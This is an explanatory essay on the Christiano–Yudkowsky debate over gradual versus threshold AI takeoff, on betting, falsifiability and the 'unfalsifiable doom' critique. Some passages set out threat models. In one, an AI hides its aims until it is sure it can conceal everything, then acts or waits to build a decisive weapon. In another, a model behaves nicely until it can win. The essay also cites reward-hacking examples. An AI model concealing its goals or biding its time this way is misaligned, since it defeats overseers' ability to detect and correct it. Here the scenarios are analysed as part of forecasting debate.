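# Do demands for near-term predictions favor gradual views of AI progress?

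## Gradual and threshold views of AI progress

Some people who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to change the world through many visible intermediate stages. Others expect the world to stay fairly ordinary until AI reaches some level of ability, and to become very different soon afterwards. Those who expect gradual change often ask the other side for near-term predictions, meaning forecasts that someone can check within a few years and well before any catastrophe. The other side usually replies that this demand favors the gradual view, because the two theories make different predictions only about the end of the process.

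In the best-known exchange on this point, in late 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered to bet against the writer and theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Christiano suggested topics such as AI benchmark scores one, two or five years out, investment in AI, and the valuations of AI companies. He expected them to disagree about many numbers, and promised to take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own. Yudkowsky replied that there was a more basic problem. In his own story, business goes on as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while in Christiano's, things grow smoothly until that growth ends the world. Both men would therefore forecast the next few years by extending the same trends. Scott Alexander (2022) wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff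 Speeds* that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead".

Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, and previously led OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to MATS's *Paul Christiano*. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing advanced models, and the OpenAI Foundation has since announced that he is joining its board. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued since the 2000s that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He had already debated the speed of AI progress in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress as drawn out as the Industrial Revolution.

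### What each side expects to see

The gradual view holds that AI's abilities and effects grow through intermediate stages that people can see and extrapolate. The threshold view holds that AI's effects change abruptly once it crosses some level, even if inputs and measured scores rise smoothly. Neither definition includes a claim about safety or disaster. Both views cover the years before takeoff and takeoff itself, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

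The threshold view allows scores to rise smoothly, though it is easily mistaken for a claim that every graph must jump. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which researchers can measure only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The underlying rate of progress is the same in both years.

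In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual view that he called slow takeoff, and he proposed a measurable test for it: world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so "slow" here describes an economy growing roughly six times faster than today's. It counts as slow because, on this view, weaker AI systems have already transformed the economy by the time the strongest ones appear. Christiano said that most of the disagreement concerned this earlier period.

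When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky objected to its description of his side as expecting growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, with no year of 3,000% growth first. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if machines consuming the solar system in a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

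Part of his reason concerns the economy more than how AI works. He believes that regulation and slow adoption hold back most of the economy, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour rather than a day adds almost nothing to output when approval takes years. In one of his examples, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would have ended a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano said that this was the main thing he learned from the conversation. He had assumed that anyone who expected world-ending prototypes to appear from nowhere must also expect hugely profitable products to do so, but Yudkowsky did not. That removed many of the easiest questions to bet on. Yudkowsky's view also makes world output hard to use as a test, because a flat economy could mean that AI has a threshold ahead of it or only that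 governments and firms are slow.

### Why a weaker version might come first

The central argument for the gradual view is that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full one. If the worse version is almost as useful and many people are trying, somebody will build it first. Christiano argued that if a group could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have paid for an AI able to transform the world, and its owners would have made enormous profits in those six months. He also argued that years before any system could improve itself to a world-ending level in a day, there should be one that could do so in a month.

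Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but denies that they must have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A precursor can also come five days before an invention as easily as five years before. He argues that a historian may be able to find a smooth line running up to almost any invention, even if that line didn't help anyone predict when the important change would come.

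Christiano's second argument addresses part of this objection. He said that sudden jumps tend to occur where few people have worked hard on a problem. Yudkowsky's favourite case of a jump in AI was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Christiano thought it showed what happens when a problem moves from individual programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory, and he put the jump at only a few years' worth of progress. Once an industry has spent heavily on a technology, its engineers have already found the easy improvements. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected the figure to reach something like trillions before the critical period.

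The gradual view therefore depends on how quickly spending grows. Christiano said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would necessarily go to the method that mattered. He argued that the first aeroplane came from a small project outside the main investment in vehicles, and that an AI industry could likewise spend a trillion dollars while the decisive method was poorly funded. Christiano thought this unlikely for AI, because a method useful for general problem-solving should also help with the many things companies already do with machine learning.

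### Why a small step might have large effects

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species have very similar brains, and natural selection added relatively few genes between their common ancestor and us. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were general enough for building nuclear plants. If a small change to a brain can have such a large effect, a small change to an AI might too.

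Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology or science. A process that steadily improves one thing can produce sudden changes in others it isn't optimizing. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but neglects to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the chief executive had been oddly indifferent to profit. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find improvements in usefulness early and in small steps.

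Yudkowsky answered that evolution's aims don't matter here. He argued that natural selection found a region of possible minds where a modest change in design brings a large gain in generality, and that AI developers could come across it too. An Alignment Forum post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, describes a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys, generation after generation, for progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, that progress should be much more continuous than it was for humans. The post leans slightly towards the view that it would be fairly similar. I think the chimpanzee comparison shows that a general mind can emerge abruptly, so progress isn't always smooth. But it is a single case, produced by a very different process from AI development, so it is weak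 evidence about how likely this is for AI.

His other argument concerns what an AI would choose to do. Suppose a system wants something that its operators would stop it from getting. If it can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions, it expects to be caught, so it does nothing suspicious and waits. If it is certain that it can hide everything, it acts. A slight rise in its skill at concealment, perhaps within a couple of hours, can therefore change its behaviour completely. In a similar case, Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, it does best to avoid suspicion for a year. The argument applies only to an AI that has such aims and judges its own chances well. A system that overrated its skill at hiding would act too soon, which would warn its operators.

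Yudkowsky also expects self-improvement to have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out just below a critical point and grows just above it.

### Speed, abruptness and catastrophe

Arguments about takeoff often conflate how fast AI changes, whether the change is abrupt, and whether it ends in catastrophe. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, and both from timelines, meaning how long until advanced AI arrives.

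Change can be very fast without being abrupt. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano described AI doubling the speed of the whole research field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. That would hardly be slow, but each doubling would give warning of the next. Opinion on speed has also shifted since the early debates. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people still find an overnight leap plausible, but that a leap lasting months could begin in a world otherwise much like today's.

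Whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt doesn't determine whether it ends in catastrophe. An abrupt change could leave people unharmed if the system that crossed the threshold did what its makers intended, and a gradual one could still end very badly. Christiano, who has spent much of his career on the risk of catastrophe, thinks smooth growth could end the world. Alexander quotes another participant in the debate, Raemon, who finds the gradual world potentially more frightening because the situation keeps changing as people try to plan, and because fairly dull AI systems might kill everyone before a superhuman one exists. So a successful forecast of smooth progress would support the gradual view without showing that AI is safe.

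Neither man is certain of his view. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky said that his model was compatible with AI producing a year of 10% economic growth, though he would count such a year in Christiano's favour.

### Falsifiability and Bayes' rule

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's model predicted "no crazy stuff beforehand, so I don't know what's prohibited". The complaint echoes the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, whereas "It will rain here tomorrow or it will not" is consistent with any weather. Popper's criterion doesn't require that the observation come soon, or that anyone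 be in a position to make it.

By Popper's criterion, both views are falsifiable in the forms their defenders gave them. A one-year doubling of world output with no earlier four-year doubling would contradict Christiano's forecast. A four-year doubling driven by AI that the world survived would contradict Yudkowsky's. But most observations people can make in the next few years are only somewhat more likely on one view than on the other, and the criterion gives no guidance on how far those should change one's mind.

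Bayes' rule does. It works on credences, the probabilities that a person gives to claims. The prior is a person's credence before some piece of evidence and the posterior is the credence after it. For two rival theories the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

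Suppose someone starts with odds of 2 to 1 for the gradual view over the threshold view, a credence of about 67% in the gradual view. She tracks ten measures of AI progress for three years, looking for a trend break, which is a departure from a measure's earlier course too large to be ordinary variation. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no break is 90% if the gradual view is true and 60% if the threshold view is true (both numbers are invented). If no break appears, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so her odds rise to 3 to 1 and her credence to 75%. If at least one break appears, the ratio is 10/40, or 1/4, so her odds fall to 1 to 2 and her credence to about 33%.

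This calculation depends entirely on the 90 and the 60. Christiano offered his bets because he believed the two views would give different numbers on many ordinary questions if they were spelled out honestly. Yudkowsky replied that the numbers would mostly be the same until close to the end.

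## The case that demanding near-term predictions favors the gradual view

If the two views forecast mostly the same numbers until close to the end, asking for near-term predictions won't do much to separate them. That would make the demand useless, but not unfair. To show that it favors the gradual view, critics need a reason why that view would tend to look more accurate even if it were false. The debate includes four such reasons. First, onlookers may credit one side for a forecast that both sides made. Second, a bet on a sudden end can't be won before the end. Third, the questions that are easiest to settle often concern things that change smoothly anyway. Fourth, people may treat smoothness as the default, which puts the whole burden of proof on the other side.

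### Credit for forecasts that both sides make

Suppose a benchmark score has risen by ten points a year for five years. Christiano and Yudkowsky would both expect about ten more points next year, so the success of that forecast wouldn't help anyone choose between their views. But people associate smooth trends with the gradual view, so after several more years of them, that view can seem to have been right.

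Yudkowsky described how this could spoil a bet. Suppose the time AI takes to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them has been getting shorter. He would see that trend as support for his view and bet that it would continue. He imagined Christiano also liking the trend and making the same bet, although Yudkowsky thought Christiano's theory should have predicted a constant time. He expected Christiano to have a similar complaint about him. Because both men could look at a graph of the trend, both would forecast from it rather than from their theories. Yudkowsky thought they would find it easier to bet if they knew only the figures for 2010 and 2011.

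Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's claims about past events. Yudkowsky had written that the people who find essays like *Takeoff speeds* convincing are the same people who were caught unprepared by AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Christiano answered that anyone who wants to say that events proved him right has to say beforehand what he expects. He accepted that their real disagreement might have no early observable consequences, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that his worldview had made great predictions or that the rival one had made bad ones.

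This rule seems fair, and it applies to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Years of smooth progress are not evidence for Christiano if Yudkowsky also expected them. AlphaGo is evidence for Yudkowsky only if his view made such a jump more likely in advance than Christiano's did, which depends partly on what one measures. An observer who writes down both forecasts beforehand can apply the rule fairly easily, so the risk of misplaced credit is a reason to keep better records but only a weak reason to stop asking for near-term predictions.

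Writing the forecasts down may also reveal that they were less alike than they looked, because two forecasters can agree on the most likely outcome and still give it quite different probabilities. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, an OpenAI system for writing code that was new in 2021. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that almost anything could happen, and argued that someone who thinks so should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. Yudkowsky agreed that he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward within two and lots of programmers adopted it.

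### Bets that pay only at the end

Late in the same conversation, Christiano said it was very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve. They seemed to have found something to bet on, but Christiano pointed out to Yudkowsky that "you don't get to win until doom". Christiano would win as soon as there was a year of 10% growth. Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, because until then such a year might still come. Christiano granted that they would need some procedure for giving Yudkowsky credit before then.

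Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier sign they could bet on. Christiano wondered whether machine learning might run into obstacles before reaching human-level performance, or whether some ability that people cared about might jump, though he noted that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect many such jumps. The discovery of a truly general method would come too late, because Yudkowsky thought the end would follow soon afterwards. Yudkowsky said that in some scenarios people might declare him right six months before the end, which would be very slightly useful. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but expected the situation to be clearer by then with or without a bet. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice. Christiano concluded that they shouldn't finalise a bet until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead.

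Later that month Yudkowsky named some events he would count as victories for Christiano, such as a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. These events were possible under his own model but more likely under Christiano's. He pointed out that none of them would count as a victory for his own view. Christiano's view didn't imply that they would happen soon, so their absence in any given year would be weak evidence against it.

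A deadline can fix part of this problem, though better records can't. If the question were whether a 10% year will come by 2035, either man could win in 2035. But the bet would test when AI transforms the economy as much as how abruptly it does so, and Yudkowsky claims no special knowledge of the timing. The two men found one dated question on which their forecasts clearly differed, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

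Reputations can go wrong in a similar way. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, imagines experts who are supposed to spot rare events but just predict that nothing will happen. One is a futurist who dismisses every new invention and ends up with the best forecasting record of anyone. In another story, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes tell the queen that the lava looks odd. She panics, nothing happens, and she punishes them. She promotes their rivals, who secretly consult a rock inscribed with the claim that the volcano is not erupting. After 500 years all her advisers consult the rock, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

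At those odds, the volcano has about a 96% chance of staying quiet throughout a 40-year career, and about a 61% chance of doing so for 500 years. Most people who always predict no eruption will therefore retire with perfect records. Alexander suggests that false alarms are more common than missed disasters, though less important, so the people who never raise an alarm look more accurate over any reasonable period.

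In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the futurist would not have the best record if people kept score properly. Someone who gives almost no probability to any change loses heavily when one happens, and over many questions some will. The futurist would have done badly on cryptocurrency, for instance. The size of the loss depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic rule has no upper limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), gives a much smaller penalty. Under that rule, an adviser who always puts the chance of an eruption at 0% loses 1 point in the year it comes, while one who correctly says 0.1% loses 0.998.

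Mowshowitz's objection works when there are many questions and someone is left to score them, but it has less force for a single event that nobody would survive. He thinks it can be sensible to ignore vague alarms about hurricanes, but says the calculation is very different for an AI or an engineered plague that might kill everyone. He also suggests that the queen work out how often warnings ought to occur and become suspicious if too many years pass without one. She could then judge how her advisers work without waiting for the volcano to erupt.

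Christiano expects AI to make the economy grow faster than it ever has, so he has little in common with the man who consults the rock. The essay applies more to his audience, because people who judge forecasters by their records so far tend to prefer whoever has raised the fewest alarms, and would do so whichever view were true.

### Questions that are easy to settle

A bet needs a quantity that both sides can look up, and many such quantities are totals or averages. A jump in one industry may hardly show in world output. Yudkowsky also thinks that output tends to return to its trend when something disturbs it, and that it will do so until an AI can act outside the ordinary economy altogether. On his view, then, anyone who watches output will see a smooth line right up to the end and may conclude that no threshold lies ahead. (The same line would eventually embarrass Christiano, who expects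 growth to speed up before the strongest systems arrive.)

Benchmarks have a different weakness. Developers train their systems to do well on them, so scores may stay on trend while becoming a worse measure of ability. Yudkowsky added that the decisive technique might at first improve little on existing tasks but do much better on a task that few people were following and nobody had graphed beforehand.

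The Codex example shows how hard it is to find a neutral measure. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano would win if Codex's income rose in a smooth exponential, and that he himself would win if it looked jumpier, but he didn't know how to quantify "jumpier". Christiano volunteered that income might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because lots of programmers would have to adopt the tool, which could slow its spread even if its abilities jumped. Yudkowsky added that competition might keep the companies' earnings well below the value of what they had made. Christiano still expected the tool's usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on when a company chose to release a new version.

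Christiano also asked whether they could at least measure how fast researchers were improving AI systems. Yudkowsky asked what quantity they would plot. He had a rough feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say progress in what. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky said the first would be a cool thing to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important.

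Christiano offered to let Yudkowsky choose the topic, so Yudkowsky was not forced to use smooth measures. Some measurable events would also count against the gradual view. Christiano said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it had cost, and he thought that if the world could end out of nowhere, $100 billion-a-year products should also appear out of nowhere. But revenue and average scores are the first measures that come to mind, and someone who watches only those could easily miss the kind of change that worries Yudkowsky.

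### Smoothness as the default

Yudkowsky's angriest comments on *Takeoff speeds* were about its starting assumption. He compared the essay to a long filibuster that kept repeating "Smooth outputs are default". As he read it, the essay shows that each argument for a sudden takeoff might fail, then returns to smoothness without having argued for it. He asked what people would think of an essay that started from fast takeoff and cast doubt on each argument for a slow one.

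The choice of default matters in the dispute over chimpanzees and humans. Christiano explained the sudden rise of humans by saying that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, and argued that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Suppose that even if intelligence is like other technologies, there is a 50% chance (an invented figure) that evolution would produce a sudden jump for Christiano's reason. The jump is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is special, so seeing it can at most double the odds that intelligence is special.

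Yudkowsky objected to assuming a high prior. He said that theories that explain away the few awkward pieces of evidence often don't deserve one. With a prior of 5% instead of 50%, the jump could multiply the odds by as much as 20. He also complained that Christiano had not worked out what evolution's returns on better brains would imply for AI. Christiano had pointed out that evolution and AI development differ, then returned to expecting smooth progress.

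Treating gradual progress as the default is reasonable if there is evidence for it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in a later conversation, argued that the history of technology provides such evidence. He said that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a field, their ideas tend to average out into fairly steady progress, and that this has been true of computer science too. A huge leap in algorithms just as AI began to speed up its own development would be an extra coincidence. Yudkowsky doubted that one could learn much about minds from the history of bridges and ships. This dispute is at least about evidence, and both sides bear the burden of proof.

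### The Ponzi parable

Yudkowsky returned to the question of defaults in early 2024 with *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, which tells a story about Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, an investment company run by Bernie Bankman. (A Ponzi scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones.) The company's spokesperson points out that everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, a gain of 20% a year. The spokesperson calls it an empirical fact that the next investors will do equally well, and dismisses every other forecast as mere theory.

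An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next investors' returns, and that predicting them from past payments requires a theory about where the money comes from. Perhaps Bankman invests well and pays people honestly, or perhaps he pays early investors with later investors' money to attract more of it. Both theories predict the payments so far, so the payments can't show which is true. Bankman's honesty is a hidden cause that people have to infer, just as a plan to cheat them would be. To decide, people have to ask which sort of business is more common.

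The spokesperson then asks whether the company is certain to fail within two years. The epistemologist can't promise that, because enough new investors might keep it going for longer, so the spokesperson declares the fraud theory unfalsifiable. The epistemologist responds with an example. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss can refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to conclude that every coin always lands heads. It is convenient when a theory is easy to refute, but many true theories are hard to refute.

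Later in the story, people who want to lift a ban on very advanced AI argue that far more capable models will be nice to their users because today's models have been. But a model hiding its aims until it could win would also be nice until then, so its good behaviour would fit either theory, as Bankman's payments did.

The parable correctly illustrates that no forecast follows from past data alone, but it supports the threshold view less than it may seem to. Its AI example is about whether systems are trustworthy, not whether their abilities grow abruptly. Christiano also doesn't simply extrapolate every trend, since he expects economic growth to depart from its current one.

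Readers have also questioned whether anyone argues like the spokesperson. One had looked for examples in 2024 and found none. Another suggested *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay that Barnett and colleagues published in November 2025. The first reader replied that Barnett and colleagues do engage with the theory they reject. They reason that if AI systems had alien drives, the systems' bad behaviour should mostly look alien, and they find that it mostly looks human. The reader thought this argument had flaws, but that a lecture about hidden causes did not answer it.

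The comparison with fraud also has limits, because most of the background knowledge that makes the fraud theory convincing is missing in the case of AI. People are suspicious of Bankman because they know how many earlier Ponzi schemes ended, and an auditor could check whether his investments exist. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, and nobody can yet audit an AI system's aims as reliably as a set of accounts.

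The same form of argument could also cast doubt on any trend. Yudkowsky anticipates this and imagines a troll who says that physicists made all their measurements of the electron's mass before 2025, so those measurements don't apply to later years. He has no general rule for dismissing the troll, and says that people have to argue about each case on its merits. He can do that in Bankman's case, because reliable gains of 20% a year are so hard to achieve that the steady payments are themselves suspicious. A defender of the threshold view likewise needs an independent reason to expect smooth AI progress before a jump.

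### Who owes predictions about the path

The gradual view requires more things to happen. For world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, somebody must build an AI general enough to transform much of the economy, and companies and regulators must let it do so quickly. Those four years must also pass without anyone building an AI general enough to end the world. Yudkowsky called this scenario "weirdly specific". His own claim about the path of AI progress is mostly that he can't foresee it. He concluded that Christiano should be the one to write down predictions, starting with the next five years, and would earn credit for whatever came true even if nobody bet against him.

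Christiano found this unhelpful. His predictions all felt boring to him because he mostly expected crazy things not to happen. If he gave forecasts for 20 surprising events and two of them happened, he wouldn't know whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky's views unless Yudkowsky had given numbers too.

The argument resurfaced in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a discussion on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, complained that Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet had produced almost nothing. Another commenter called this unfair, saying that Yudkowsky thinks the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, while Christiano claims to know a good deal about both. The commenter argued that Christiano should therefore list the concrete events he expects from smooth progress, and Yudkowsky would bet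 against the list as a whole, since someone who finds the future harder to predict should be willing to bet against any sufficiently ambitious set of forecasts.

Turner replied that only Christiano would be taking a risk under this arrangement, while Yudkowsky judged the results against an unstated baseline. He said he would think better of a formal proposal with agreed rules for settling the questions and scores for both men. Simple arithmetic supports him. If Christiano made ten independent forecasts and gave each a 90% chance, the chance of all ten coming true would be only about 35%, so one failure would not discredit him. To bet against the list, Yudkowsky would have to say how many failures he expected, which would be a near-term prediction.

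The proposal shows that someone can doubt a detailed forecast without having a detailed alternative. It also explains why the two sides differed so much in how many checkable predictions they offered. Christiano thought this difference counted in his favour. His view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also bear on ordinary near-term questions, where other people could show he was wrong. If Yudkowsky's view had no bearing on any such question, Christiano said, "that seems like an important asymmetry".

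## The case that a theory with no early predictions deserves less credence

Matthew Barnett later made a broader version of Christiano's complaint in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted international controls that could halt dangerous AI development. Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused, while he put it below 20%. He objected that they rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster, which made their theories appear unfalsifiable. He argued that people who could make such sweeping claims with high confidence should almost certainly be able to forecast something earlier that would help others judge whether they were right. To Barnett, Yudkowsky's answer that endpoints are easier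 to predict than the path to them seemed like a cop-out.

As Barnett understood it, MIRI's argument has three premises. First, somebody builds a unified AI agent with its own long-term values, which it can hide. Second, the agent rapidly improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible. Third, its values have almost nothing to do with the ones its developers tried to give it. The conclusion is that the agent takes over the world and kills everyone. Only the second premise is a version of the threshold view. The third could be true even if progress is gradual, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

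Barnett later founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three returned to the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. They set a fairly modest standard. They asked for a theory with evidence behind it, and said it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) as proof. They call a theory about how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and no testable ones about earlier systems.

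This standard avoids some of the objections to Christiano's bets because it doesn't require anyone to forecast world output or benchmark scores, which may stay smooth whichever view is true. A theory about what training does to an AI's aims should have some bearing on the systems that companies have already trained.

### Four complaints in one word

Critics who call a theory unfalsifiable may mean that it isn't science, that nothing has raised its probability above a low starting point, that its supporters have shown no special insight, or that its supporters are far too confident. These complaints need separate answers.

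Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's methods to theology because, in their view, the pair's book supports elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings with long chains of abstract reasoning and hardly any observation. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies a similar standard to all the probabilities that people give for an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is roughly 95–100%, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's is 10–20% and the investor Marc Andreessen's is 0%. The essay contrasts these figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who consulted parish records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the same records, but the AI estimates can't be checked that way because there are no records of human extinctions.

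*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize founders, grants that arguments for a likely catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. The complaint applies equally to low estimates, because if nothing can correct Yudkowsky's 95%, nothing can correct Barnett's figure of under 20% either. Cosmos Institute recommends that researchers test narrower claims instead, such as whether a particular kind of training produces deceptive behaviour. That is good advice, but it isn't a reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

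The complaint about priors does give a reason for less credence. Barnett thinks the record of technological progress makes the prior probability of catastrophe low, so people should be sceptical of purely theoretical arguments for it. If a theory predicts nothing that its rivals don't, observations can neither raise nor lower its probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who shares many of MIRI's worries, replied to Barnett that the rival theories are then equally unfalsifiable. The case for less credence therefore depends on whether the prior should be low. The history of technology suggests a low prior if AI is simply another new technology. Cosmos Institute points out that one could also class extinction by AI as a species-level catastrophe or as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and that there is no principled way to choose.

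Barnett and colleagues defend their low prior with an example. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Both theories fit the cookies, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The example reverses Yudkowsky's Ponzi parable and has the same limit, because people know how coworkers usually behave but not how superhuman AIs would. Companies also train chatbots to be friendly, whereas the coworker chose to bake, so a chatbot's friendliness is weaker evidence of its aims than the cookies are of the coworker's.

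Yudkowsky and Soares believe that theory alone can raise the probability of catastrophe. They argue that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control once they had the technology. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire drives that coincide with helpfulness only for now. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a brain learns during its lifetime. They say gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, so developers should have much closer control. When their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one reader objected that gradient descent adjusts those parameters through a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA. People can assess this exchange before any forecast comes true, and if the comparison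 with evolution is a good one, it already strengthens the case for catastrophe.

Barnett and colleagues also give the threshold view a low prior. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares hold, engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work on the first try with an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line, since most technologies develop incrementally. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between its early model GPT-1 and GPT-5. But small steps give warning only if an AI's behaviour at one step shows what it will do at the next. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it does, and compare AIs to captive dragons that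 will roast their keepers when fully grown, however slowly they grew up.

The complaint about insight is a criticism of the people who hold the theory. Barnett wrote that, to his knowledge, MIRI had made no major prediction in 20 years that was later confirmed by evidence, and had produced no important practical insight into AI. Another commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, had mocked the approach that led to neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power. This record matters to people who can't evaluate the arguments themselves and need to decide whom to trust, but much less to those who can, because someone with a poor record may still make a good argument.

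In 2025, Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI but was speaking for himself, said that Yudkowsky had presented his views on how people would build advanced AI as guesses, and that Yudkowsky's case for danger never depended on them. Sabien added that MIRI's core predictions about AI at its current level were coming true, including deception, hacking, drives that emerge in training, and brittle proxies (substitutes for a goal that stop matching it in new situations).

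A participant in the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting this sort of failure, because researchers had described it years before MIRI existed. In the 1998 paper *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Someone who predicts more failures of this kind shows that they know the field, but many other people in the field would predict the same.

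Barnett doesn't apply his criticism to everyone who fears AI. When Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would say the same of him, Barnett answered that he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He had plenty of criticisms of MIRI but thought it had reasoned more honestly than the average participant in the debate.

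Some readers distrusted Barnett and colleagues' motives because Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Barnett replied that he had been publicly sceptical of arguments about AI risk since at least 2023, before he intended to start a company. Another participant noted that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. Yudkowsky answered that he had also received a separate gift, partly to leave him freer to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. These facts may help readers decide how much to trust each side, but not whether its arguments are sound.

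The complaint about confidence is the hardest to answer. Barnett accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but objects to putting the chance of catastrophe above 80%. Someone who starts at 5% (an invented figure), or odds of 1 to 19, needs arguments and evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 76 to reach 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Reaching 95% takes a ratio of 361. The three premises in Barnett's summary create a similar difficulty. If the conclusion needs all of them, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. For an overall probability of 80%, each premise would need a probability of about 93%.

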